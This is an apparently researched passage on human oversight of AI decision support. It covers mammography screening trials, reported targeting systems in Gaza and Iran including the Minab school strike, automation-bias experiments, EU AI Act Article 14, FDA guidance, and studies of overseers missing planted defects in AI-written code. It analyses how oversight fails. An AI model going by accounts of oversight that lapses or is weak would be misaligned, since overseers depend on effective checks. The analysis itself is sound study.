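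Even here, some relevant facts are not in the image, such as a lump that a woman has noticed but the mammogram does not show. In the Swedish programme, women can report symptoms at screening, and the radiologist can recall a woman for this reason if the image cannot safely be called normal. Symptoms accounted for 169 of the 1,110 recalls in MASAI's AI group. Among the first 80,000 participants, they accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls at scores of 1 to 9 but only 11 of the 416 at a score of 10. The single reader was therefore acting on symptoms as well as checking the program's work. If a programme let AI clear low-scoring images alone, as the calculation above implies it should, it would need another way to act on symptoms.

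The programme accounts for family history by screening women at higher risk more often. Women with a moderate hereditary risk (a lifetime risk of 18 to 29%) have a mammogram every year. Women who have had breast cancer also have one every year for ten years after surgery. Other women are screened every 18 months or two years. MASAI included only 113 women with moderate hereditary risk and found no cancers among them, so it provides almost no evidence about how well the score works for this group.

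### Results from other programmes

The 29% increase in detection may not carry over to other programmes. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), points out that MASAI took place in one country with one AI system, one type of machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, and those with less than two years' experience were not allowed to read alone.

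The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two other prospective trials. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00–1.09). In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which one radiologist read each examination, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The pooled detection ratio was 1.13 (interval 0.83–1.55), but the reviewers advise against using it because the trials were designed to answer different questions. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Germany's PRAIM study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from its software or from letting radiologists see the AI's scores and marks as they read. If the second explanation is right,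 hiding the AI's output to prevent automation bias would also lose some of the gain in detection.

Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely on it too much, and say that any programme using it needs to monitor the algorithm's performance. Waiting for interval cancers would take about two years, but a programme could check performance sooner by sending a random sample of low-scoring examinations to a second radiologist who cannot see the score or the first reader's verdict. In the example with 10,000 examinations, sampling 5% of the 9,000 read once would add 450 readings and reduce the saving in readings from 45% to about 43%.

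## AI target nomination in war

In target nomination, software searches intelligence data and proposes people or places to attack, and a person decides whether to approve the strike. A radiologist has most of the relevant facts in the image and often learns later whether she was right, but an officer deciding whether to attack a building has neither advantage. The people inside may change within the hour, and after a strike it can be hard to establish who they were.

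### What the law requires

Two rules of the law of armed conflict govern the decision. Their main treaty text is a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but both accept the two rules as binding.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

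Distinction is mainly a question of relevance, because the attacker has to know which facts show that a person is a fighter or that a building now serves a military purpose. Proportionality also requires weighing the consequences of an attack. The law gives no rate for exchanging civilian lives against military advantage, so no formula can set the decision threshold, and a commander has to judge it however much data she has.

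Suppose the enemy keeps weapons in the basement of a block of flats, which holds 5 people at noon and 60 at night. Destroying the weapons brings the same military advantage at either hour, but a strike that would be lawful at noon may be unlawful at night. The time of day is therefore relevant. A fresh look at the building is also relevant if it could change the decision, but the enemy may move the weapons while the attacker waits for it.

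### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known account of Israel's targeting software is *‘Lavender’*, by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to him as a system that learned from data about known militants and then scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Its inputs reportedly included contacts with known militants and frequent changes of phone or address. It marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

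According to these officers, the army relied on Lavender almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Officers could adopt its lists without checking why it had marked someone or looking at the underlying intelligence. In the extract published by Longreads (2024), one officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to confirm that it was a man. *Israel’s lethal AI* (Nover) gives the reported error rate as 10%.

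The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and facilities as targets instead of people. An article in The Conversation summarises an earlier +972 report, in which a former intelligence officer called the Gospel "a mass assassination factory". The article also describes a third reported system, which alerts the army when people marked by Lavender return home, often to their families.

The army disputes this account. It told reporters that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives (The Washington Times, 2024). Its longer statement, published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. The army says analysts must examine every target independently and assess the expected civilian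 harm of each strike.

Nobody outside the army has verified either version. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says verification would require full access to the army's systems. The scores, the error rate and the 20 seconds rest on anonymous testimony, and the army's description rests on its own word. The two accounts are partly compatible. For example, a written rule that analysts must examine each target does not show that they did so in the first weeks. But the accounts conflict on whether the software predicts who is a militant.

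Researchers also disagree about how long the reviews took. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say the early reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably wrong. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they say that Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, the main problem may have been that people deliberately set the decision threshold too low, which more attentive reviewers would not have corrected.

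### What the reported figures would mean

If the 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of how many people it attacked by mistake. The figure also covers only errors about whether a person belonged to an armed group, not errors about whether he was at the address or who was with him, which are the facts that proportionality depends on.

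Even membership may have been the wrong thing to predict. One of Abraham's sources said that the training data included civil defence workers, who are normally civilians under the law. The reported inputs could also become less relevant during a war. Frequent changes of address might help to distinguish militants from civilians in peacetime, but they are much less useful when bombing has displaced most of the population.

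One officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 18,500 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work, at half an hour each. The shorter review has little value if the officer checks only that the target is male, because that catches every woman the system marked by mistake but none of the men. More time would help only if officers used it to examine evidence that could change the decision, such as recent evidence of who was in the house.

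Abraham's sources also said that the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking militant. If this is true, a limit set in advance partly replaced judgement about each strike. In its statement, the army rejects this and says that it assesses each strike individually.

### The school in Minab

The US military used AI in its 2026 war against Iran. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer described this use publicly in March, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combined intelligence from many sources and proposed courses of action.

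Maven's role in the war's deadliest known targeting error is much less clear. On 28 February, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry and described it as ongoing. Most of what is known comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

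The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that US analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. NDTV also cites a report that officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school, which is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image.

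This was an error in the intelligence, not in a model. Any program that read only the main database would have found a military site there, however well it worked. The age of the record was itself a warning. Suppose, to invent a figure, that 5% of military sites become civilian each year. A record that was correct seven years ago would then have about a 30% chance of being wrong today:

chance that the record is out of date = 1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30

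Checking would have taken little effort. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites a Reuters finding that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

Officials told Bloomberg that some personnel relied too heavily on the AI system Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, these staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. That would resemble automation bias, except that they may not have been able to see the analysts' contradicting remarks, which were in a separate system.

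Other accounts give AI a smaller role. Semafor's sources blamed people, and its article notes that the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, not for fixed sites already identified. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* concludes that available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the stronger claim that Maven recommended the site, but this claim is unconfirmed.

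Maven can also make its own errors. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites older Pentagon data in which Maven was right about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. But the reported causes of the Minab strike do not include such an error.

The pace of the campaign left less time to find the error. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. That average does not measure the time staff spent on each target, because many people worked at once and some targets had been on file for years. But officials said the order for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for finalising targets, and that the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was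 a war crime.

### The aircraft identification experiments

People can also make deadly mistakes by trusting a correct machine too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports an experiment on both kinds of error with 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as tail shape to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each image.

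After answering, most participants received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. Random advice should contradict a first answer about half the time, so they probably switched in nearly half of the disagreements. With AI advice, the estimated rate of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The 16% estimate is uncertain because few participants were near the top of the scale. Only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

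Switching also includes accepting good advice, so it is not the same as automation bias. In the practice rounds, participants were right only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a system's advice if the system has supposedly been tested extensively.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table includes only AI advice, and its last three rows cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

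| Result | Comparison group | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch to correct advice, share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the comparison group to follow wrong advice. Their greater skill at the task may partly explain this, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the comparison group came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues think military training and education about AI helped, but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

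They also conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This is doubtful, because they seem to have counted people who were right from the start, and kept their answer when the AI agreed, as having rejected correct advice. They say they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people in five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, would receive advice about 1,560 times in total, including the times the AI agreed with them. The analysis has 1,592 cases, about twice as many as it should have if it included only disagreements.

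The experiment could not test what happens when a system gives no warning, the error officials described in the Minab case. The task also involved no civilians, and mistakes had no consequences. The experiment can show how people respond to advice about what an object is, but not whether they would notice that a building is now a school or judge the expected harm excessive.

### How much human judgement is enough

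The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, says AI should assist human decision-makers, not replace them. It recommends using AI to inform decisions made at human speed, not to speed them up to machine speed. Since 2021, it has also recommended that states ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, if they are unpredictable or target people, and restrict the rest. A system that only nominates targets falls outside these proposed bans because a person approves each strike. But it may differ little in practice from an autonomous weapon if that person has only seconds to decide and no access to the evidence.

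The US standard is more flexible. A Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The US government argues that the right level depends on the situation. A crew defending a ship from a missile may have seconds, while planners of a strike on a fixed site may have weeks. But the phrase does not specify how much time or evidence a reviewer needs, and the directive covers weapons, not every program that proposes targets. The head of US Central Command said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack in the Iran war, but this did not lead anyone to discover in time that the site in Minab was a school.

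Others argue that decision support can reduce civilian harm. An analysis in Lawfare blames the Minab strike on a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, not on the use of AI, and says the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly. After the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine intelligence for inconsistencies and for facts that would disqualify a target. Such software could compare an old record with recent images far more often than analysts can.

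Whether civilians benefit depends on what the military does with the time AI saves. Kahn and colleagues cite a US Army unit whose 20 people, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. The army could use that gain to check each target more thoroughly or to strike more targets. If, for example, AI halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, from 4% to 2%, but the number of strikes rose from 100 to 300, the number of wrong strikes would rise from 4 to 6.

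Evidence from actual conflicts is thin. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early US military AI reduced harm in Somalia. Civilian harm increased after the AI was introduced, but the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so the increase alone does not show that AI was the cause. Separating the effect of the AI from that of the looser rules would require comparing similar strikes planned with and without the AI, using targeting records that the military has not made public.

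## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it does not cover target nomination. Article 14 describes what an overseer must be able to do, from understanding the system to switching it off, but it does not set a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch.

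### What Article 14 requires

The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the system or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to put in place. These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

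Under the current text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers to do the following, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
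- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

If a high-risk triage system recommends sending the headache patient home, the nurse must therefore be able to refuse. But nothing on the list specifically requires the system to alert her that nobody asked how quickly the pain came on. The item on automation bias, which applies particularly to decision support, requires only that overseers can remain aware of the tendency. A nurse who is aware of it can still accept a bad recommendation.

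The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In those fields, a false match could lead to the arrest of the wrong person.

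According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, providers must comply with the duty from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. For high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products subject to other EU safety laws, the duty takes effect on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the duty to these dates in a 2026 amendment, partly because European standards bodies had fallen behind on the technical standards meant to spell out the requirements.

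Even detailed standards may not settle what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess such a requirement. An inspector can check that a stop button works, but checking that somebody will press it at the right moment is much harder. The paper adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules.

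### The American test for clinical software

In the United States, the possibility of human review can exempt software from regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets them in its non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, so a program that reads mammograms cannot qualify. It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision without replacing her judgement.

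The fourth criterion, on oversight, is that the software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used. It also recommends that the output show what is unknown about the patient, such as missing or corrupted inputs.

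This last recommendation addresses missing information more directly than Article 14 does. But like AMIE's list of missing information, such a display can include only facts that the designers anticipated or the model checked for.

The FDA does not accept that a clinician can independently review advice about a critical, time-sensitive decision, because she is unlikely to have enough time. For example, it does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from her weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it. The agency also believes that urgency makes automation bias worse, according to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance by the consultancy Innolitics.

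Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA moved the time limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still did not define "time critical". A sepsis alert that gives a few hours' warning might leave time for careful review on a quiet ward but not on a busy one.

Software that fails the American test remains a medical device, which the FDA can regulate. It is not banned, and no law automatically requires a second person to check it. Both the American test and Article 14 concern what the product enables a person to do. A developer could meet the American test with clear explanations that busy clinicians never read, although the FDA says some developers may need to test usability.

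### Oversight as signal detection

If oversight is a form of signal detection, as Gaube and colleagues argue, its success depends on how often the overseer catches errors and how often she rejects good outputs. She can catch an error only if a cue (evidence that something is wrong) is available and she notices it and interprets it correctly.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The overseer has access to a cue for 40 of the errors. She notices the cue in 34 of these cases and reads it correctly in 30, so her sensitivity is 60%:

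share of errors caught = (40 / 50) × (34 / 40) × (30 / 34) = 30 / 50 = 60%

Breaking the figure down this way helps identify a remedy. Cues can be hidden, late or scattered across systems, as they reportedly were before the Minab strike. A crowded screen or lack of time can stop an overseer from noticing a cue. How she interprets it depends on her experience, expectations and the downsides she sees to intervening. Gaube and colleagues suggest feedback on past outcomes as one way to improve interpretation, but the Allegheny call workers received none. Training about automation bias might help an overseer notice or interpret cues, but it would not help with the 10 errors that left no cue.

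The overseer in the example corrects 30 outputs, but she also wrongly rejects 10% of the 950 correct ones. She could therefore spoil up to 95 outputs, though the number could be lower because her own decision may sometimes be as good as the one she rejected. With her oversight, as many as 115 outputs are wrong (the 20 errors she misses plus the 95 she spoils), compared with 50 without it.

This can still be worthwhile if the system's errors are more harmful than hers. In the example, each error she corrects would have to be more than 95 / 30, or about 3.2, times as harmful as each one she introduces. That condition is easily met if the system's errors are missed emergencies and hers are needless scans. It is less clear whether it is met in bail decisions, where the two errors harm different people. The required ratio also depends on how good the system is, as the table shows for an overseer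 with the same two rates.

| Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Corrected | Spoiled, at most | Harm ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 30 | 95 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 6 | 99 | 16.5 |

An overseer who clearly helps with a poor system can therefore make a good system's results worse. In practice her rates would probably change, since people who rarely see an error tend to check less carefully.

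The same arithmetic explains the two-person rule for biometric identification. Suppose two people with these rates check each match independently and both have to confirm it. A false match gets through only if both miss it, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so 8 of the 50 errors remain instead of 20. But because either person can reject a match, 19% of the correct matches are also rejected, or about 180 instead of 95. This trade-off makes sense if a false match leads to an arrest and rejecting a correct one only means looking for other evidence. The gain is smaller if both people see the same blurred image and make the same mistake.

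### Whether people can do the job

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people are generally unable to do what such policies expect of them. He adds that the policies can make matters worse by offering false reassurance about flawed algorithms and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency adopted the system. Article 14 starts later in the process, after somebody has decided to sell the system.

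The field evidence supports part of this critique. Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode, and clinicians in Nairobi adopted over half of the harmful advice they received. But Allegheny's call workers often corrected scores that were too low, so people do catch some errors.

In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024), people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI at the task and lose when the AI was better, which fits the pattern in the table above.

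This result is less damaging to Article 14 than it may seem. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" to mean doing better than both the person and the machine, and it is the most demanding of their three standards for effective oversight. An overseer can also reduce harm by taking over when the system fails or by catching some of its worst errors. A study that counts all errors equally could miss that benefit.

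The way a task is set up can also make oversight ineffective. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of students' answers. The experts had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer that the AI was likely to misjudge.

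The same paper cites a theory that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. Article 14 deals mostly with power and knowledge. A system could formally meet the article's requirements and still leave a tired, bored person approving outputs too fast to check them properly.

### Active checks that miss hidden defects

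An overseer can also work hard and still miss the error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who used an AI agent to write short Python programs. The paper distinguishes perceived oversight (how carefully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (the checks others can observe) and effective oversight (whether people found and fixed the defect).

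Each participant completed six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check despite a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code. The table covers the 71 hidden-defect tasks with a recorded result.

| What participants did | Tasks |
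|---|---|
| Checked the code beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28 of 71 (39%). In one task, the program had to calculate a member's balance, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. That test had a high value of information, while the repeated example had little or none.

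Most failures therefore occurred before participants had any cue to notice. Once they had produced evidence of the defect, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases. Telling them to be more vigilant would probably have helped less than showing them which requirements nobody had tested.

Confidence was a poor guide to success. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which they left the defect unfixed. Time was a better guide. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Seeing a visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from six people.

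After three tasks, participants learned how their programs had performed. They then fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%. They did not run extra checks more often, but the checks were better at exposing the defect. This suggests that feedback helps, although practice may explain some of the improvement.

The 39% figure does not apply to hospitals or courts. The researchers planted the defects, the tasks were short, and nobody suffered if the code was wrong. Success also varied from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Experienced professionals might do better, since advanced programmers had a success rate of 57%, compared with 17% for beginners. But two-thirds of the programs contained a defect, and people may be less alert where errors are rare. A programmer can also test a suspicion in seconds by running the code, whereas a physician reading a transcript has to arrange a call to question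 the patient.

The gap between activity and effectiveness is more likely to carry over to other fields, because it does not depend on anything specific to software. The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's drafts also read and edited them without reliably improving the diagnosis. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. The researchers work for Microsoft, and 12 of the developers apparently do too, so the developers' habits may partly reflect one company's culture. Regulators should still be wary of treating logs that show overseers opened every case and clicked through every screen as evidence of effective oversight.

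### Accountability and a real choice

Besides catching errors, an overseer can explain a decision, listen to an objection and take responsibility for the result. A defendant who believes that a risk score was based on somebody else's criminal record needs a person with the authority to look into it. Oversight might therefore be worth having even if it left the number of errors unchanged. But these benefits would not justify an overseer who makes decisions much worse, and a deployer could provide an appeal process without having someone approve every output.

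Accountability depends on what the overseer could know and do. On the usual philosophical account, people are morally responsible for harm only if they contributed to it and understood enough about the situation. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation may use the overseer as a scapegoat for failures she could not have prevented.

An experiment with a simulated delivery drone suggests that making oversight safer can weaken this sense of responsibility. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch the drone enter ten critical situations. Each time, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. There were six possible actions, but a simulated AI system could block those it judged unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one. The correct action was available in each of the first nine situations, but every action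 in the tenth led to a crash.

Participants with only one action available made better and faster decisions but felt less responsible for the crash. Those with two, four or six options felt about equally responsible, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. The support therefore improved safety only when it left participants no real choice. They could still reject the single action, but across all groups participants rejected all the options offered in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not solve the problem.

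The experiment measured feelings of responsibility, which are not the same as moral or legal responsibility. It also does not show whether people with more options would have saved the drone when the support wrongly blocked an action, because the support was never wrong about which actions to block in the first nine situations. The case for human oversight rests largely on such errors, since letting the system act alone would be safer if it were always right. An overseer with only one option cannot correct the system when it is wrong.

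Faas and colleagues agree with earlier researchers that such a "pseudo-choice" should not satisfy the AI Act. The wording of Article 14 partly supports this view, since the overseer must be able to override or reverse an output as well as disregard it. A reviewer who can only approve a recommendation or leave a dangerous situation unresolved lacks that ability in any useful sense. Regulators will have to decide how much of an alternative the law requires, and whether the overseer must also have the time and information to choose it.
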